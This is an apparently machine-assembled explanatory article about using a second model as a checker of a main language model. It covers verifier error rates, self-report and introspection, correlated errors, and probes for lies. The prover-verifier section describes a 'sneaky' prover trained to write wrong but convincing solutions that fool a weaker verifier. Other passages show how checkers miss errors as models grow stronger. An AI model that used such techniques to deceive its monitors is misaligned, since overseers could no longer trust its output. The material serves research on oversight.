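# Using a second language model to check a main model, and what self-report can show

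## What a second-model check is and what it is asked to show

In a second-model check, one language model, or a component attached to it, judges the output of another. The model being judged is the *main model*, and whatever judges it is the *checker*. The checker may be a small model that reads finished answers, a classifier that reads numbers from inside the main model, or the main model itself with some extra weights switched on. Some people use a checker to find out whether an answer is right, and others use it to find out what happened inside the model that produced the answer. Evidence that settles one question can be useless for the other.

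### How a model gets from text to an answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word in a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a small network that then refines each token's numbers separately (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*, or hidden states.

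The final layer of a language model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score, *uᵢ*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(*uᵢ*) by the sum of exp(*uⱼ*) over all tokens *j*. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The reader sees only the tokens drawn. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by dividing the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

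*Weights* are the stored numbers that determine how the model computes its activations. Pretraining adjusts them on enormous amounts of text to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. It does this by minimising −log *p*(next word), which does not measure whether the text is true. Jurafsky and Martin point out that these training algorithms cannot ensure that the generated text is correct.

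*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts. It can change all the weights, or leave them frozen and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that an operator can switch on or off. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

### What the checker gets to see

Some people call a companion component that audits a main model its "shadow self". No standard architecture goes by that name, and two systems that share the label may have nothing else in common. The term also has an older sense, from Carl Jung, who used it for the part of the psyche that a person hides. Fortune (2023) reported that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose used Jung's term when he asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot whether it had a shadow self. In Jung's sense, the shadow self would be what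 an auditor looks for rather than the auditor itself.

Actual companion components vary a good deal. IBM's SOFAI system, which the company describes in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, has separate evaluators that compare a model's answers with internal policies, ethical standards or rules for the task, and the system can ask for a better version if something seems off. The built system closest to the "shadow self" label is *Split Personality Training* (2026), which keeps an honest reviewing persona in an adapter that stays off while the main model answers. SOFAI's evaluators read answers from outside, whereas the reviewing persona runs on the main model's own weights, so it makes sense to sort checkers by what they have access to:

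1. **The text.** The checker reads the question and the answer, and perhaps the reasoning that the main model wrote out.
2. **Probabilities or repeated samples.** The checker also sees how probable each word was, or it sees the answers the main model gives when someone asks the same question many times.
3. **Activations.** The checker reads the numbers inside the layers. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read one property from them.
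4. **The main model's own weights.** The checker is the main model, or a copy of it, often with an adapter added. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), for example, trained a single LoRA adapter that causes fine-tuned models to describe behaviours that the researchers had implanted in them.

Van Duijn and colleagues review the research on self-knowledge in language models and conclude that a model's words, probabilities and activations carry different amounts of information about how reliable its answers are.

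A small separate model that sees only the main model's text is therefore an outside observer. If two different internal states lead the main model to write the same sentence, the checker cannot tell them apart from the text. It can still guess, since hedged wording may often accompany real uncertainty, and a checker with a long record of the main model's errors may learn to predict them well. But this is inference, like a reader's guess at an author's mood, and connecting the two models does not make it introspection.

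In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li distinguishes "extrospective" explainers, which interpret a model from outside, from introspective ones. Li defines a model as having *privileged access* to itself if it explains itself more faithfully than a second model does when both have the same resources and the same view of the first model's inputs and outputs. The comparison matters because a model could otherwise score well by simulating its own behaviour and commenting on the result, and an outside model could run the same simulation. Li notes that an outside explainer has only as much access as someone gives it.

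An exact copy of the main model is a less obvious case. In most current models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A copy that receives the complete original text, including hidden instructions, therefore computes essentially the same activations, and a question added at the end does not change them. A small model with different weights computes different activations when it reads the same answer, and these reflect how it processes the sentence itself. The copy has the relevant information but may still describe it badly.

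### Three claims a check might support

The simplest claim is that **the answer is true**. This is a claim about the world, so a checker can support it with an encyclopedia or a calculation, without information about how the main model works. The checker's *miss rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. When a model judges whether its own answer is correct, the procedure is called *self-verification*, but the claim is still about the world.

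A different claim is that **the answer matches what the model internally represents as true**. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses this to distinguish dishonesty, which is stating something "believed" to be false, from incompetence, which is stating something false that the system assesses to be true. It acknowledges that researchers often lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true, and that honesty is then "operationally undefined". This problem arises whenever a checker has seen only text and has no independent knowledge of what the main model learned.

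Honesty and truth do not always go together. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a man whose paranoia makes him believe in a bribe that never happened. The call he makes is honest but not truthful. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models can also generate false content when they hold the corresponding knowledge, so its training method records both whether the model has the knowledge and how it answers. Some evidence suggests that honesty and truthfulness differ in practice as well. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, found a weak positive relation between factuality and honesty overall, but OpenAI's GPT-5, a model since superseded, scored highest on factuality and lowest on honesty. This result comes from one set of tests in one language, but it is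 enough to show that a good factuality score cannot stand in for an honesty score.

The clearest demonstration of what it means for a model to represent something as true is Othello-GPT, a case that Van Duijn and colleagues recount. This small model was trained only to predict legal moves from lists of moves and was never shown a board, yet probes recovered the full board position from its activations. When researchers edited the position inside the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The edits are stronger evidence than the probes because they showed that the model used the information, whereas the first probes were complicated enough that they might have computed the board position themselves. For a fact about geography, the ideal evidence would likewise include both a probe that recovers the fact from the activations and an edit that changes the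 model's answers to match.

Partial belief complicates this further. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists several ways to interpret a question put to a model that leans 60 to 40 towards one answer, including as a request for its best guess or for its degree of confidence. An unqualified answer may be an honest best guess and still mislead about how confident the model is.

The last claim is that **the model is in some particular state**, such as uncertainty or the pursuit of a hidden goal. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own knowledge, reasoning, goals or states. It counts as *introspection* here only if it is accurate and the state it describes caused it. Li's definition is stricter, since it also requires privileged access. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of introspection, because a model can describe itself correctly by drawing on text about language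 models in its training data. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue that current tests often fail to separate real self-knowledge from this kind of general knowledge or from text-based self-simulation. People, too, sometimes give sincere but false explanations of their own choices, which psychologists call *confabulation*. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. Distinguishing them requires access to the state by some other means, to check whether the report changes with it.

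### Sydney, the capital of Australia

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the main model answers Sydney. The model could have produced this answer in at least three ways, listed below with invented probabilities.

| How the answer came about | Text | Probability of each city | What the activations carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the wrong fact | Sydney | Sydney 0.90, Canberra 0.08 | Sydney as the capital |
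| The model favoured Canberra, but the random draw fell on Sydney | Sydney | Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.25 | Mostly Canberra |
| Hidden instructions told the model to lie | Sydney | Sydney 0.90, Canberra 0.02 | Canberra as the fact, Sydney as the reply |

The wrong-fact case is plausible. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes the reasoning of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on which city the Sydney Opera House is in. The model lists Melbourne and Brisbane, adds "Then there's Sydney, which is the capital", and settles on Petersham. The remark could be true in the sense that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, but in a list of Australian cities it looks more like the common mistake of thinking Sydney is the capital of Australia.

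A **text-only checker** can reject the answer in all three cases if it has learned that Canberra is the capital or can look it up. That is enough for a user who only wants the capital. If the checker learned the same mistake, it will accept the answer. Either way, it cannot tell whether the main model was wrong, unlucky or lying, because its input is the same in each case.

A **checker that sees probabilities or repeated samples** can identify the unlucky draw. Over twenty attempts at a temperature of 1, the model in the middle row would answer Sydney about five times and Canberra about fourteen. At a temperature of 0.5, Sydney's share would fall from 25% to about 11%. This supports the claim that the model was not settled on Sydney. The other two models would each answer Sydney about eighteen times in twenty. High agreement can therefore come from a firm mistake or a consistent lie, and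 the checker cannot tell which. It also has no grounds for calling Sydney correct without outside evidence.

A **checker that reads activations** may be able to tell a mistake from a lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to lie about the capital of Australia. They then used the logit lens, a technique that shows which word each layer favours at each position. The lie began to form in the middle layers, at the formatting tokens just before the reply. Activations can therefore contain signs of a lie before the model states it, at least when the prompt openly asks for one, but an unprompted lie may look different.

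To say that the model lied, the checker also needs reason to think that the model represents Canberra as the capital. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for statements that a model "believes" to be false, uses working criteria for belief because belief is hard to establish in general. One applies when a model is known to have done well on training text that it could not have predicted without absorbing the fact. For some well-known facts, the study treats which model is being tested as essentially irrelevant. That is reasonable for a large model and the capital of Australia, but the Petersham example suggests more care with small models.

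A **checker built from the main model's own weights** can draw on the same internal information and describe it in words. If fine-tuning had given the model a habit of naming the wrong capital to certain users, an adapter of the kind Shenoy and colleagues trained might produce a description of that habit, which a probe for truth and falsehood could not do. The description is still only text, so someone has to test whether it depends on the internal state it describes. Such a checker also inherits the main model's factual errors. If the main model learned the wrong capital for Australia, the checker may accurately report that the answer matches what the model represents as true, even though the correct answer is Canberra.

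## Checking an answer from its text alone

A checker that sees only text can be useful because many people only want to know whether an answer is right. A program gives the checker the question and the main model's answer, often with a source document, and asks for a verdict. This may be a yes or no, or a score that the program compares with a threshold. If the answer passes, the program shows it to the user. Otherwise, the program can ask the main model for another answer and check that one (*resampling*), or send the question to a stronger and more expensive model or to a person (*escalation*). It can also withhold the answer or attach a warning.

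When a checker is given a source document, it judges whether the document supports the answer rather than whether the answer is true. It counts a true statement as unsupported if the document does not contain it, and it does not catch the document's own mistakes. If a travel brochure calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a checker that does this job perfectly will accept "Sydney".

Resampling helps if the wrong answer was an unlucky draw. If the main model learned the wrong fact, resampling mostly produces more rejections, and escalation makes more sense. Since the text looks the same in both cases, the program has to choose between resampling and escalating without knowing which case applies.

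### What the error rates mean for the user

Suppose the main model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 10% and its miss rate is 40%. It accepts 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones. Its *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, is therefore 90%. The *verifier gain* is this precision minus the main model's own accuracy of 80%, or 10 points. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to compare 37 models.

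Writing *a* for the main model's accuracy and *f* for the false rejection rate:

precision = *a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)β]

verifier gain = precision − *a*

The gain is positive whenever the checker accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones (1 − *f* > β), which is a weak requirement. A second case, with a better main model and a slightly higher miss rate, shows that the size of the gain depends heavily on how good the main model already is.

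| | Main model 80% right, β = 40% | Main model 95% right, β = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 25 |
| Right answers rejected | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 120 | 25 |
| Precision | 90% | 97.2% |
| Verifier gain | 10 points | 2.2 points |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 40% | 79% |

The gain of about 2 points is better than it looks because only 5 points were available, and the share of wrong answers that reach the user falls from 5% to 2.8%. Mistaken rejections are a bigger problem. Because most answers are right, a false rejection rate of 10% produces 95 mistaken rejections, against 25 correct ones. If each rejection goes to an expensive model, most of that money is spent rechecking answers that were already right. If it goes to a person, the person may stop paying attention. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) write in *GauntletScore*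 that, in expert review, flagging a true statement takes up an expert's time and teaches people to ignore the checker.

Both columns are realistic. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard for document summaries where, as of October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported content to between 6.5% and 19.2% of summaries.

Verifier gain also predicts what resampling can achieve. Lu and colleagues show that if the program keeps asking the main model until the checker accepts an answer, the share of right answers approaches the checker's precision. They tested this on 144 pairs of main model and checker with up to ten attempts per question, and the prediction fitted better as the number of attempts rose. The prediction is somewhat too high when questions differ in difficulty. A question that the main model nearly always gets wrong adds few accepted answers to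 the precision calculation, but with unlimited attempts it still ends with one accepted answer, which is probably wrong.

### Prompted judges and small trained checkers

The easiest checker to set up is a *prompted judge*, a general language model instructed to assess the answer. It needs no training, but running a good one on every sentence is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) was built to reduce that cost, using a small model that only compares claims with documents. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote MiniCheck's training examples, which included realistic factual errors that were hard to spot. The 770-million-parameter checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

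The same project assembled LLM-AggreFact, which is still the standard test for this task. It combines 11 datasets of claims and documents, with human labels for whether the document supports each claim. The test portion has 29,320 claims. Checkers are scored by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%, the same as one that flips a coin.

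Scores on this test have changed little. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a later MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters at 77.4%, between two general models, Qwen3-32B at 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2%. Hobbs and Hinson report that by 15 November 2026, *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, held the top five places. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system scored the same, with a margin of error of about a point either way, so the order at the top means very little. The test labels are public, so any of these systems may have seen them in training.

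A single score also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave the same 495 claims to GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model from OpenAI that cost $8.93 per thousand claims, and to Jev, a decision model that cost about 5 cents per thousand. Their balanced accuracies were 73.8% and 73.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14%, a difference much too large to be chance. The published counts imply that Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, 27% against 18% for Jev.

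How far a checker's rejections can be trusted depends on how often the main model is right. Only 60% of the claims in the sample had support, so both checkers had many unsupported claims to catch, and precision was 84% for Jev and 89% for Astra. If their error rates stayed the same for a main model that is right 95% of the time, more than four in five rejections by either checker would be mistaken. The share would be slightly higher for the better checker, because it rejects more.

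Many systems try to combine low price with high accuracy by running a cheap checker first and escalating its low-confidence verdicts to a more expensive one. Do Rosario and Atef simulated this with Jev and Astra. The combination scored 74.1% at $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of Astra's price. Escalating the same number of claims at random was just as accurate, so the saving came from using Astra less often rather than from choosing which claims to escalate. The combination also accepted 19% of unsupported claims, noticeably more than Astra alone, which an operator who looked only at accuracy and price would miss.

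Hobbs and Hinson's system combines checkers differently. It breaks a claim into parts, puts each part to at least two models as a closed question, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the system accepted more of the supported claims than the strictest of the three models did alone (82.5% against 79.7%) but caught fewer of the unsupported ones (77.5% against 79.5%). Their balanced accuracy was indistinguishable. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they froze it before the test and published its verdict on every claim.

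Splitting the claim did help with long news articles. A typical error there is a summary of several sentences with one wrong detail, such as an incorrect quantity or two sides swapped. A single model reading each summary whole caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. The combined system caught 33 but still missed the other 42%, and this is the kind of text that people most often ask a model to write.

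Small checkers can also learn to reason before they answer. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale and then a verdict. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 57.5% for a version trained without the rationales. The training data came from the benchmark's development portion, which may account for the model's small lead over MiniCheck-7B.

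In a more revealing test, Rao and colleagues turned grade-school word problems into pairs of claims, one with the correct result and one with a plausible wrong number, so the checker had to do the arithmetic to tell them apart. Their model got 52.2% right and MiniCheck-7B got 51.3%, barely better than guessing. Additional training that included 398 such claims raised the score to 61%. A checker that compares wording well may therefore be unable to tell whether a calculation is right. When Rao and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a simple reward, the model increasingly said yes when a claim reused the document's phrases.

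### Checking step by step

When a checker sees a long argument instead of a bare answer, it can judge each step separately and catch a solution that reaches the right result by bad reasoning. But it also has many more chances to overlook something.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested this on olympiad mathematics. Three strong models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours. They graded strictly, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without proper justification. They marked 58% of the steps as correct.

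The researchers then ran 29 checkers on the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. The weaker checkers failed by accepting nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, had a balanced accuracy of 54.3%. Together with the study's other summary score, this implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. Checkers that were better at solving hard problems themselves generally did better, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check them.

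Training a checker specifically to score steps did not guarantee that it would do so well. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained this way, had led an older, easier test with a score of 78.3, but it scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues argue that such models learn to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which differs from whether the step is valid. Letting a checker reason for longer helped a good deal, but taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts did not. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so the ranking is out of date. It is still easy to accidentally build a checker that accepts everything, which would have a false rejection rate of zero despite catching no errors.

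Pandit and colleagues also looked at one of the reading failures in detail. A proof by Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases but left one out, and a fairly strong open checker accepted the step. This sort of error is hard to catch by checking an answer claim by claim, because the problem is a missing claim rather than a false one.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how much harder omissions are to detect than other errors. They took written reasoning about 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, and planted one of three kinds of error: a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. They caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions but only 39% of the omissions. Omissions were also the hardest error for all six models given the same task, which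 detected between 30 and 68% of them. When the checker made five attempts at each of 50 explanations with omissions, it missed the omission every time in more than half of them.

The checker caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error, with false alarms on 20% of clean explanations in both cases. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the clean explanations. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, since every explanation leaves out things the writer considers obvious, and people can disagree about which gaps matter. The test also used moral reasoning about pictures, which is very different from answering factual questions. But omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in model reasoning that had no planted mistakes.

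### Stronger main models and subtler errors

A checker's miss rate also depends on the main model, because different models make different mistakes. The same checker can do well with one main model and badly with another. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how β changes when the main model improves and the checker stays the same. The main models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which solved grade-school mathematics problems. The checker, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, saw the problem and the worked solution but not the correct answer, which the researchers used only for measurement.

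The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest main model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The increase levelled off among the three largest models, whose results were too close to tell apart. Rajput and colleagues attribute the increase to better models making subtler and more convincing mistakes. The 0.5-billion-parameter model often writes something visibly broken, while the larger ones tend to make a mistake in a single plausible line.

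Their grading could also explain the rise in β. They counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the stored one, and by that standard even the 32-billion-parameter model got around 70 of 300 grade-school problems wrong, which seems like a lot. If some of those were right answers in an unexpected format, a checker that accepted them was correct but was counted as missing an error. Such cases would make up a larger share of the "wrong" answers as real mistakes became rarer, so β would rise even if the checker was no easier to fool. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but its direction has some independent support from Pandit and colleagues, whose human graders avoided this problem. In their study, checkers caught errors most easily in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three proof writers.

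A stronger checker lowers β. Rajput and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model 200 hard competition problems and varied the checker. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, and the larger GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, so a system using it would have sent nearly half of its questions to the expensive model. Rajput and colleagues blame excessive rejection for the lost saving, but their figures suggest it disappeared mainly because the cheap model was too weak for the task. That model got 39% of the problems wrong, and a perfect checker would have escalated all of those. GPT-4.1 rejected about 74 wrong answers and roughly 18 right ones, which is a fairly good record.

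Many operators have no independent record of which answers were right, so they use the checker's verdicts to estimate the error rate. Rajput and colleagues ran a loop in which a stronger model corrected the rejected answers and the main model trained on the corrections. The error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3% throughout, while the true error rate of the delivered answers moved between 14 and 32%. The training was damaging the main model, but the checker-based estimate did not reveal this. Even without any training, the system had a true error rate of about 13%. An estimate based on the checker's verdicts leaves out the errors the checker misses, so an operator needs at least a small, regular sample of answers verified another way.

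Rajput and colleagues propose a limit on how far such a loop can improve a model. Let *q* be the share of the main model's answers that are wrong. The checker catches errors in a share *q*(1 − β) of all answers and wrongly accepts a share *q*β. Only the caught errors lead to corrections, so only they enter the training data. If training removed all of them and changed nothing else, only the accepted errors would remain, and the error rate would be *q*₀β₀, where the zeros mark values before training. In the example with 800 right answers out of 1,000, *q*₀ is 0.2 and β₀ is 0.4, so the floor is 8%. The miss rate β would rise during training. Once the caught errors had fallen from 12% of answers to 2%, the checker would be accepting 8 of every 10 remaining errors.

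Training on some errors usually fixes a few others too. If each percentage-point drop in caught errors also removes γ points of accepted errors, the floor drops to *q*₀β₀ − γ*q*₀(1 − β₀). With γ at 0.5, the floor in the example falls from 8% to 2%. The floor therefore depends heavily on γ, which nobody has measured for language models. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, *q*₀β₀ was 33.4% and the error rate settled at 24.9%, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.83.

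The floor is a conjecture. In the simulation, the researchers used a simple classifier and a checker with a built-in blind region, and they acknowledge that this design produces a floor almost automatically. They could not test the prediction on real language models because every training loop they ran made the main model worse. The study comes from a small company, AltSlate Labs, and used models that were already old when it appeared in August 2026. Each training result comes from a single run. This weakness does not affect the measurements of β, which needed no training, but they cover only mathematics.

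### Work that is easier to check than to produce

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. For example, people who could never solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is right. If the same holds for a model's work, a weak checker can supervise a strong main model, at least on suitable tasks.

Pandit and colleagues offer some support for this. They had the three proof writers check their own solutions and found that the share of steps a model judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had written correctly. That is a low standard, though, because a checker that accepted every step would agree with the human graders on every correct step and no others, which would make the two shares equal. The result shows that the models nearly always did better than such a checker, but not how much easier checking is than writing.

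Formal proof is a much clearer case. Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly models, write mathematical proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Who wrote the proof and how convincing it sounds don't affect the check. Barring a bug in that program, the miss rate is zero for the statement as written. A proof that leaves out a case, the kind of error people and models overlook most often, fails the check.

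A reader still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. A definition with a missing condition can turn a deep theorem into a trivial one, and Lean will accept the proof. This leaves the reader much less to check, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. But most questions have no formal version, so Lean can't check whether a summary is fair or whether Canberra is the capital of Australia.

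Computer code lies somewhere in between, because running it shows what it does. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, had a coding model with 7 billion parameters write eight solutions to each problem and ran the available tests on all of them. If several passed, the system kept the one the model had given the highest probability. They graded the chosen solution on additional tests. On four benchmarks, this method matched or beat a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, with scores of 62.7% and 56.6% on BigCodeBench. The smaller model needed about a quarter of the memory and still ran faster. The comparison slightly favors the smaller model, since the larger one had only one attempt and no tests to select by.

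The quality of the tests limits this method. Galanti and colleagues found that retrying still recovered a lot of accuracy when the models had to write their own tests. On BigCodeBench, the main obstacle was that the tests did not separate right programs from wrong ones. On LiveCodeBench, many problems also had no correct program among the attempts, so a checker had none to pick. Running code is reliable, but choosing test inputs and deciding what the code should do with them takes the same kind of judgement as checking any other answer.

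Another approach is to change the main model so that its answers are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this early on in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They started from a problem they saw when they trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

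Their remedy was a training game between a large model, the *prover*, and a small checker, the *verifier*. It went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a role along with each problem. As a "helpful" prover it earns its reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing. As a "sneaky" prover it earns its reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
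3. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, go into the next round's training data for the verifier.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that passed. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, although nobody had trained it on human judgements. By the end its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, and many more of them were correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

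The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget, and within that range larger verifiers were harder to fool. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

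This training game is the most direct response to the problem that a checker misses a larger share of errors as the main model becomes more capable, because it trains the stronger model to write solutions that a weaker one can follow. The evidence covers only grade-school mathematics, and the human test of the sneaky solutions was a pilot whose design the researchers describe as flawed. The game also needs problems with known answers, since the reward depends on whether each solution is correct.

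## Why a model tends to accept its own mistakes

A skilled checker can still be a poor choice for a particular main model if it misses the same errors that the main model makes. Suppose two reviewers read the same false statements and each accepts a share *p* of them. If one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both accept a share *p*². If they tend to miss the same statements, the share is larger:

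share that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same statements. With *p* = 0.3, both reviewers miss 9% of the statements at ρ = 0, 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1, where the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

The formula comes from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The share of mistakes that both reviewers miss is then the average product of their two scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. When both reviewers have miss rate *p*, the covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general form for reviewers with different miss rates: *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

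In a second-model check, the main model acts as the first reviewer, because every wrong answer it gives is an error it has already missed. The checker misses a fraction *p* + ρ(1 − *p*) of those errors, which is the first formula divided by *p*. With *p* = 0.3, it misses 30% of them if the two models' misses are unrelated, but 65% if ρ = 0.5. An operator who tests a checker on a general collection of false statements can therefore badly underestimate how many of the main model's errors it will accept.

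Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a well-written wrong option can mislead almost anyone.

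Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. When the key contained a mistake, any model that made the same mistake got credit for it. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often most for those from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

Even very different kinds of checker can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models such as Jev, and found that the general models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. That may help explain why passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to a stronger model gained so little in Do Rosario and Atef's simulation. The overlap may come from similar training text, or from disagreement among the human raters, since two good checkers will both appear to be wrong when the label is wrong.

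### Checking oneself, a relative or an unrelated model

Lu and colleagues tested how much the relationship between the two models matters. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, ranging from sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge. Each checker read a problem and an answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked a model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family.

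Models that were more accurate on the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family when checking, and slightly fewer from other families. Training the Qwen models to reason had a similar effect. They solved more problems and gained more from checking other families' answers, but gained less from checking their own.

The researchers also measured how similar two models' written solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the models came from different families. Model family is therefore only a rough guide to how similar two models are.

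These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of similarity between the models from the effect of skill. When a strong model checks its own work, there is less room for checking to improve the answers, and the errors are probably subtler. The models it checks from other families are often weaker. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if similarity did not matter.

Lu and colleagues propose a different explanation: strong reasoning models gain so little from checking their solutions because they have already checked them. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its solution, any error left in the final answer has survived that check, and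 a second check by the same model is likely to fail in the same way.

This is plausible, but four families differ in many other ways, and the word "wait" does not show that the model checked anything properly. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that such rechecks seldom led to a correction. This does not count much against the explanation, because most rechecks are of steps that are already right. To settle the question, we would need to know the share of *wrong* steps that rechecks catch.

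Gorbett and colleagues cast more doubt on the advice to choose a checker from another model family. They gave 15 open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, the same true and false claims to judge, and used probes to read a verdict from each model's activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

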